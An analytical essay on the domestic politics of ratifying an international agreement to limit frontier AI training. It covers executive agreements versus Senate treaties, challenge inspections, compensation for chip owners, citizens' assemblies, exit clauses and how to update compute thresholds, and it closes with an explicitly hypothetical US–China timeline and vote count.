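If an AI agreement were applied provisionally, states could start exchanging incident reports and coordinating limits on chip exports while legislators considered the rest. In the United States, a president would still need a statute to impose compulsory inspections or licensing. Provisional application would also be easy to stop, because under the Vienna Convention a state can normally end it by telling the other states that it does not intend to join.

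Using it for the most disputed provisions could backfire. Legislators might feel that the president had presented them with a finished deal, and voting No would mean dismantling something instead of declining to start it. That could help the agreement pass by making a No vote seem riskier, but it would also give opponents a fair complaint about how the president won approval.

### The case for and against avoiding the Senate

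The practical argument for avoiding a Senate treaty vote is speed. The Chemical Weapons Convention waited more than four years for its vote, and AI developers can train several generations of models in that time. The law professor Oona Hathaway, whose work Nyarko discusses, also thinks treaties have weaker democratic legitimacy than agreements that both houses approve, because the House doesn't vote on treaties. A third of the senators can block a treaty that most legislators support.

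The argument against executive agreements is that opponents are less likely to respect one their representatives never voted on. Secrecy can make this worse. *The Failed Transparency Regime for Executive Agreements* (Hathaway, Bradley and Goldsmith, 2020) criticises the US government's poor disclosure of these agreements. *The Rise of Nonbinding International Agreements* (Bradley, Goldsmith and Hathaway, 2022) finds that non-binding political commitments are increasingly overshadowing both treaties and executive agreements. Congress responded in December 2022 with a law requiring monthly reports to its leaders on binding agreements and certain non-binding ones. The State Department must also publish most of them within 120 days.

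The climate agreements support this argument less than one might expect. Biniaz notes that 22 senators urged Trump to leave the Paris Agreement without complaining that Obama had bypassed the Senate, and that Trump did not complain of this either when he announced the withdrawal. They objected to what they thought the agreement would do. Trump also left the climate convention, even though the Senate had consented to it. But the Senate had done so more than thirty years earlier, and few of the senators who approved it were still in office to defend it. A recent vote by both parties might have protected it better.

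Biniaz still thinks the Paris Agreement did not need a Senate vote, but in the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's *CleanLaw EP112 Transcript* (2026) she discusses the need for bipartisan consensus if climate policy is to last. These positions are compatible because a president can have the legal power to join an agreement without the support to keep the country in it.

An executive agreement or political commitment would save time in setting up a channel for reporting AI incidents, with little risk, because the channel would impose almost nothing that a later president would want to undo. But a strict limit on AI training would need an implementing law, so a president who avoided a vote on the agreement would still face the same fight over that law.

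## Ways to win lasting domestic approval for an AI agreement

A strict limit on AI training would need votes in Congress whatever its legal form. A president who wanted one would have to persuade legislators to pass it and, ideally, to defend it under the next president. Governments have several ways to win that support, and nearly all require money, time or a concession that the foreign partner will want in return.

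### Opposition legislators in the negotiations

Politicians who help shape an agreement can warn negotiators about terms that will not pass, and they find it harder to attack the result. President Wilson took no senators to the Paris peace conference in 1919, and the Senate rejected the treaty he brought home. In 1945, the American delegation that negotiated the UN Charter included Tom Connally, the Democratic chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and Arthur Vandenberg, an influential Republican. The Senate approved the Charter by 89 votes to 2. In 1985, the Senate set up a bipartisan group to follow arms talks with the Soviet Union, and three years later it approved the INF Treaty by 93 votes to 5.

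Both successes had other likely causes. The Charter came at the end of a world war, and President Reagan, who signed the INF Treaty, had a reputation as a hawk. The senators who monitored the Kyoto talks achieved little, because governments had settled the exemption for developing countries two years earlier. National legislators made up more than half of the Convention on the Future of Europe, but French and Dutch voters still rejected the constitution it drafted. Involving legislators early probably helps most when they will vote on the agreement themselves and its main terms are still open.

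One way to win lasting approval for an AI agreement is to bring in opposition senators before the government decides which countries and military systems the limits will cover. Senators who specialise in defence and doubt the idea would be the most useful, because colleagues would learn more from their endorsement than from a supporter's. Some House members should take part too, because both houses would vote on the implementing law. The president would lose some secrecy and freedom to bargain. A sceptic could leak the American position, or win concessions and still vote No, as Jon Kyl did on New START.

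### Limits on rivals that people can check

Senators objected to Kyoto because it exempted China. An AI agreement could set the same limits for both countries, but senators would also ask how they could know China was complying. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues includes detailed rules for checking this. Each country would have 120 days after the agreement took effect to list every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, with serial numbers where available, and would then update the list every 90 days. If the agreement's Executive Council called for a "challenge inspection" of a suspicious site, the host country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours.

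Opponents would quickly notice that either the United States or China could veto an inspection of itself, because the council must approve each challenge inspection unanimously and those two countries would be its only members at first. Under the test ban treaty, 30 of the 51 council members can approve an inspection over the suspected country's objection. Removing the veto would make the AI agreement more convincing, but Chinese inspectors could then demand entry to American sites that Washington wanted to keep closed.

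The draft would also require written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors for any training run between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations. A Chinese official could stop an American university from training a medium-sized model, and the treaty's opponents could campaign effectively on that. Negotiators could instead let inspectors observe and report while each government licensed its own developers, but each country would then depend more on the other's honesty.

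Most voters could understand a rule that every large cluster of AI chips must be in a listed building that the other side may visit, but few would follow an argument about counting operations. Less intrusive methods are not ready. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), international proposals depend on tools such as on-chip meters and cryptographic proof of how developers trained a model, which do not yet exist at the standard governments need. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) adds that an agreement must specify which types of chip to track, and leaves open whether people could break a limit with consumer graphics cards.

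The debate over the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty suggests that an AI agreement should set any computing limit well above what a small hidden cluster could reach. The treaty banned nuclear explosions of every size, so opponents could argue that some would be too small to detect.

### Paying those who would lose

Presidents won Senate votes for the Chemical Weapons Convention and New START by accepting conditions and promising money, mostly to address worries about security. Compensation, by contrast, goes to the people and companies that would lose income under an agreement, so that they have less reason to fight it.

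In 1962 President Kennedy asked Congress for power to cut tariffs, and offered retraining and income support to workers who lost their jobs to imports. The AFL–CIO supported the bill. But the rules were so strict that no workers qualified until 1969, and by the early 1970s the federation had turned against freer trade. Rising imports would have strained its support anyway, but after seven years in which no workers received the promised help, unions had little reason to trust another such promise.

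Chip owners would be the most obvious losers under an AI agreement. Scher and colleagues suggest that the government could take the chips for public use, for which the Fifth Amendment requires fair payment. At the 2025 price of about $500,000 for sixteen H100 chips, buying a million would cost about $31 billion. Owners would lose much less if they could keep running existing models. If the government only restricted how owners used their chips, courts would probably not require payment unless the rules destroyed nearly all of the chips' value, so owners would be paid only if Congress chose to pay them.

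Many voters would resent paying rich technology companies to stop doing something dangerous. Payments to construction workers, or to towns that had counted on taxes from a data centre, would be easier to defend. Compensating researchers would be fairly cheap. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 technical staff. Giving each of them $500,000 a year to work on safety would cost $2.5 billion a year.

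Congress could write the implementing law so that compensation starts when the agreement enters into force and stops if the United States withdraws. Recipients would then have a reason to support approval and, later, to lobby against withdrawal.

### Citizens' assemblies before approval

A citizens' assembly is a group of people, chosen by lot to resemble the population, who hear from experts, discuss a question and vote on recommendations. Ireland has the best-known record of using them. Its Constitutional Convention recommended same-sex marriage, which 62 per cent of voters approved in 2015. An assembly of 99 citizens then considered abortion, which the constitution almost entirely prohibited. The Gazette reported that they voted by 64 to 36 per cent to allow it without restriction in early pregnancy. A parliamentary committee also recommended a liberal law, and 66 per cent of voters agreed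 to remove the ban in May 2018.

Elkink, Farrell and colleagues (2020), in *The death of conservative Ireland?*, used an exit poll of 3,779 voters to test whether the assembly had influenced the result. About a third of them were asked and answered questions about it. With age, religion, party and attitude to abortion held constant, voters had about 41 per cent higher odds of voting Yes for each of three factual questions about the assembly they answered correctly (e^0.347 ≈ 1.41). For an otherwise evenly balanced voter, that would raise the chance of voting Yes from 50 to 59 per cent. If unanswered questions count as wrong, the odds are only about 20 per cent higher. Trust in the assembly made no difference.

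This is weak evidence that the assembly changed votes. One of the three questions asked whether only supporters of repeal had sat on it. Voters who disliked its verdict were more likely to suspect that, so their opinion of repeal may have shaped their answer, rather than the other way around. Polls throughout 2018 also showed a Yes majority close to the final result. The assembly may have had more influence on politicians, who had avoided the subject for years and could now point to ordinary citizens who had studied it.

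Referendums have also failed after citizens' assemblies, first in Canada and later in Ireland. Assemblies in British Columbia and Ontario recommended new voting systems. In 2005, 58 per cent of British Columbia's voters said Yes, short of the required 60, and in 2007 Ontario's voters said No by a wide margin. In 2024, Irish voters rejected two constitutional changes on family and care that had followed a citizens' assembly, though the government had altered the assembly's proposals. *Does deliberation help deliver informed electorates* (Suiter and Reidy, 2020) found that Irish people's votes matched their own values more closely when deliberation came before a referendum. That is good for democracy, but it would help an AI treaty only if the treaty fitted those values.

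Experiments test more directly whether a panel's verdict sways other people. In Oregon, about two dozen randomly chosen voters study a ballot measure for several days, and the state prints their findings in its official voters' pamphlet. In 2010 a panel opposed a measure for longer mandatory prison sentences by 21 to 3. John Gastil and other researchers showed the panel's statement to some participants in an online survey, and reading it changed how they intended to vote. The measure still passed with about 57 per cent of the vote. A panel can persuade the people who read its statement without changing the result, because many voters never read it.

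Most assemblies on AI have dealt with local or national questions. New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI* reports that forty residents of Snohomish County, Washington, approved 35 recommendations on how their local government should use AI. In November 2025, forty people from French-speaking Switzerland met for four days and made 20 proposals, including a federal AI office and labels for work made by humans. EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) groups these proposals under five issues, which do not include international agreements. In a survey beforehand, 31 per cent of 734 residents wanted the Swiss government to be mainly responsible for governing AI, and 7 per cent chose international organisations.

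The Swiss organisers also had trouble recruiting a balanced group. About a tenth of the 7,000 people they wrote to answered the survey, and 177 volunteered. People on the right made up 11 per cent of those who answered but only 7 per cent of volunteers, and the organisers' weighted draw corrected only part of the gap. Republicans could easily dismiss an American assembly with the same problem.

*Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (Landemore, 2026) proposes a global assembly independent of governments and AI companies. The campaign Citizens' Track on AI wants to make citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. A global assembly might produce fairer rules, but it would do little to persuade the US Senate, since Americans would fill only about 4 per cent of the seats if seats were allocated by population.

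Assemblies in the states of undecided senators would probably do more. They would have to meet before negotiators finished the text, because a foreign partner could refuse any change the assemblies recommended afterwards. The government would also have to accept the risk of an unwelcome answer, such as a vote against admitting Chinese inspectors.

### Whether and when to hold a referendum

Chirac and Santos called referendums they did not need to hold, and lost them. A government with a choice has good reason not to put the first version of a long agreement to a popular vote, because a long text gives opponents many things to attack. It should also avoid promising a vote that it may later cancel. French leaders got the Lisbon Treaty through parliament, but critics have held the lack of a referendum against them ever since.

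A government that puts a policy to a vote may be more likely to win if people have already lived with it. Edinburgh asked residents in 2005 whether they wanted a charge on driving into the city, and 74 per cent said no. Stockholm introduced a charge for seven months in 2006 and then held a referendum, in which a narrow majority voted to keep it. The cities and schemes differed, so the comparison is only suggestive, but Stockholm's voters had seen the traffic fall. It would be harder to win support for an AI limit this way, because people would notice if new models stopped appearing but wouldn't see a disaster that the limit had prevented. A trial could at least show whether inspections worked and whether they leaked secrets.

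Winning a referendum does not settle the matter permanently. In 1975, two years after Britain joined the European Community, 67 per cent of voters chose to stay in. In 2016, a majority voted to leave the European Union, its successor.

The United States has no national referendums, so the choice of whether to hold one matters mainly for other countries. Where opponents can demand a referendum, as in Switzerland, negotiators can only limit the damage from a rejection by letting the agreement enter into force without that country.

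### Review, relaxation and exit

A legislator who doubts an agreement may accept it if the country can leave it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, examines how a limit on training compute should loosen or end. Finke assumes that China and the NATO countries have signed and that some other states could still develop advanced AI, though with much less capacity. The paper first surveys earlier treaties, most of which are also discussed here.

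| Agreement | Duration | Notice required to leave | Use of the exit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | To the end of 1936, then until a member ended it | 2 years | Japan, 1934 |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | 25 years, then made permanent | 3 months, for extraordinary events | North Korea, 2003 (disputed) |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, 1972 | Unlimited | 6 months, for extraordinary events | United States, 2002 |
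| Biological Weapons Convention, 1972 | Unlimited | 3 months, for extraordinary events | None |
| Montreal Protocol, 1987 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 4 years | None |
| START I, 1991 | 15 years, with 5-year extensions | 6 months, for extraordinary events | None |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | Unlimited | 1 year, after the first 3 years | United States, twice |

None of the treaties surveyed defines when it has achieved its purpose and can end. They mainly cover what happens when a country wants to leave before then. Finke gets two details about withdrawal wrong: the Non-Proliferation Treaty requires three months' notice, not six, and Japan gave notice 12 years after signing the naval treaty, not 24.

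Finke proposes four criteria for a condition that would relax the limits:

- **Accuracy:** it should track whether the risks have really fallen, even if companies with money at stake try to satisfy it cheaply.
- **Sovereignty:** it should leave governments a plausible way out if they change their minds about AI.
- **Verifiability:** governments should be able to agree on whether the condition holds.
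- **Precedent:** it should resemble clauses that have worked before.

The list follows Finke's order of importance. No condition does well on all four criteria. A fixed end date is easy to verify and has good precedents, but it is inaccurate because developers could spend the last years preparing to start again. Progress in safety research would be more accurate, though governments might disagree with an expert panel about how much was enough. A period without AI accidents is easy to check, but it would not show that development would be safe without the limits. Someone who wanted to keep the limits could also cause an accident on purpose.

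Finke therefore recommends a five-year agreement. During that time, a new organisation would propose conditions for relaxing the limits, covering AI that escapes human control, catastrophic misuse and severe social disruption. If governments could not agree on the conditions after five years, they could extend the agreement by two years or end it. A country could also leave earlier because of extraordinary events, with four months' notice. The notice period is based on a scenario in which a country outside the agreement starts building a large data centre. The fastest such project took about four months, so a member that gave notice at once could resume work in time to stay ahead.

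Specifying the conditions later postpones the hardest question. Finke does not grade this approach on accuracy, the most important criterion, because its accuracy depends entirely on what the new organisation proposes. A government that wanted the limits to end could also block both the conditions and the extension.

An easy exit makes a Yes vote less risky for a doubtful senator, but it also makes the agreement less able to restrain the next president. Any five-year period includes at least one presidential election. A new president who gave notice on 20 January would be free of the limits by 20 May. The requirement of extraordinary events would be a weak obstacle, because the departing country decides which events qualify. Short notice would also worry foreign partners, since a rival could prepare in secret and announce its departure when it was ready.

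Scher and colleagues prioritize durability. Their proposed agreement has no end date. A country could withdraw with 12 months' notice, but during that time it would have to give up or disable all its large chip clusters. After it left, other countries could still attack its AI projects if they had credible evidence that it was trying to build superintelligence. Few senators would regard this as a real right to leave, so the agreement might lose the votes that an exit clause usually wins.

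Negotiators could compromise by giving parts of the agreement different durations. The training limits might expire after five years unless governments renewed them, while chip registers and inspections continued. Even if the limits expired, each side would still receive warning if the other prepared a large training run.

### Slow ratification and fast-changing AI

By the time legislators approve an agreement, its limits may be out of date. The Chemical Weapons Convention took four years to reach a Senate vote, and the EU took 20 months to ratify the Framework Convention on AI. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, after 18 months a fixed limit of 10²⁴ operations would allow models as capable as those that needed about 5 × 10²⁴ at the start, which is more than DeepSeek-R1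 took. After four years, the equivalent figure would be about 8 × 10²⁵. A single invention can also lower the computation needed suddenly. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut it about sevenfold.

Some researchers reviewed by Scholefield and colleagues conclude that treaties are too slow and recommend voluntary standards. Others prefer a framework treaty, in which legislators approve the purpose, institutions and basic duties, and governments settle the details later. Two of these researchers, Villalobos and Maas, would list the later agreements in advance and set deadlines for negotiating them, so that the framework does not remain empty.

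How quickly governments can update a framework treaty depends on where they put the details. Protocols are further treaties, so each country has to ratify again. The US Senate approved the UN climate convention in 1992 and five years later made clear it would not accept a protocol like Kyoto. Governments can change annexes without new ratification if the main treaty allows it. The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets a two-thirds majority of its members tighten the limits on chemicals it already covers, and the change binds them all. The Senate approved that arrangement by 83 votes to 0. Adding a new group of chemicals required a formal amendment, which governments agreed to in 2016 and the Senate approved only in 2022.

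AI limits might need more frequent changes than either method has usually produced. Scholefield and colleagues report proposals to review compute thresholds every year or even every couple of months. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of a technical body could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Executive Council approved it.

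Legislators could reasonably object that this gives the most important decision to distant officials whom voters cannot remove. Opponents of EU treaties have long made the same complaint, and under this draft it would be accurate for most countries. The United States and China, as the council's first members, could together amend even the main text without any other country's consent. A British member of parliament who voted for the agreement would be accepting whatever those two governments later decided. Americans would have a veto, but the president's representative would exercise it rather than the Senate.

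American courts might not enforce changes that an AI treaty's members agree on after joining. In 2006 a federal appeals court ruled that a decision the Montreal Protocol's members made after the treaty took effect was not binding law in the United States, partly because the court doubted that Congress could hand lawmaking to an international body. An American regulator would probably need power under a US statute to put each new AI limit into effect.

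Legislators could instead approve a range within which officials may move the limit, and require a new vote for anything outside it. If the computation needed for a given capability keeps falling threefold a year, officials who lower the limit to hold capability steady would use up a tenfold range in about two years and a hundredfold range in about four. A narrow range would give legislators more control, but they would soon have to vote again.

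### A US–China limit from draft text to Senate vote

Suppose the United States and China consider banning training runs above 10²⁵ operations, and the American president wants the Senate to approve the ban as a treaty. An optimistic timetable might look like this.

| Months | Step | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0–3 | Legislators from both parties help set the American negotiating aims | Sceptics insist on covering Chinese military data centres, so the treaty must cover American ones too |
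| 3–6 | Citizens' assemblies meet in three states with undecided senators | A few million dollars, and the risk that they reject Chinese inspectors |
| 6–12 | Negotiators agree on 20 challenge inspections a year that neither side can veto | Chinese inspectors gain the same access to American sites |
| 12 | Both presidents sign a five-year treaty with four months' notice to leave and an annex that can tighten the limit tenfold | The next president can leave quickly, and developers can wait for the treaty to expire |
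| 12–18 | Congress writes an implementing law with $20 billion in compensation | Taxpayers' money, some of it for unpopular companies |
| 18 | The Senate votes on the treaty and both houses vote on the law | Voters have no direct say, because there is no referendum |

A made-up example can show how these measures interact. Suppose 50 senators would support the first draft, in which each side can veto inspections of itself. Removing the veto wins nine more but loses two who fear inspections would expose military secrets, making 57. Adding the five-year term and the exit clause wins eight and loses one who thinks a temporary limit is pointless, making 64. Adding conditions and compensation wins six and loses two who object to the spending. The treaty passes with 68 votes, one more than the 67 it needs. The count omits the assemblies and the early involvement of legislators because they would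 work by making senators more willing to accept the other terms.

With such a small margin, the president could not give up any of these terms. If China insisted on keeping its veto over inspections, support would drop to 61. This is a realistic risk, because China argued during the test ban talks for making inspections harder to approve.

The delay would also change what senators were voting on. If the aim was to stop at the capability achievable with 10²⁵ operations in month 0, the limit would have to be about 2 × 10²⁴ by month 18. That would use up so much of the annex's tenfold range that officials would have to return to the Senate after only about seven months. Negotiators could start the range at the lower figure, but senators would then be approving a limit five times stricter than the one they first discussed.

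If the opposition won the next presidential election, the new president could leave the treaty within four months. The companies and towns receiving compensation would have a reason to object, as would defence officials who valued the inspections in China. The treaty's text could allow one extension at the end of its five-year term without another Senate vote, as New START's did when Presidents Biden and Putin extended it in 2021. But that clause might lose some of the eight votes won by the five-year term, because the limit could then last longer without those senators' consent.
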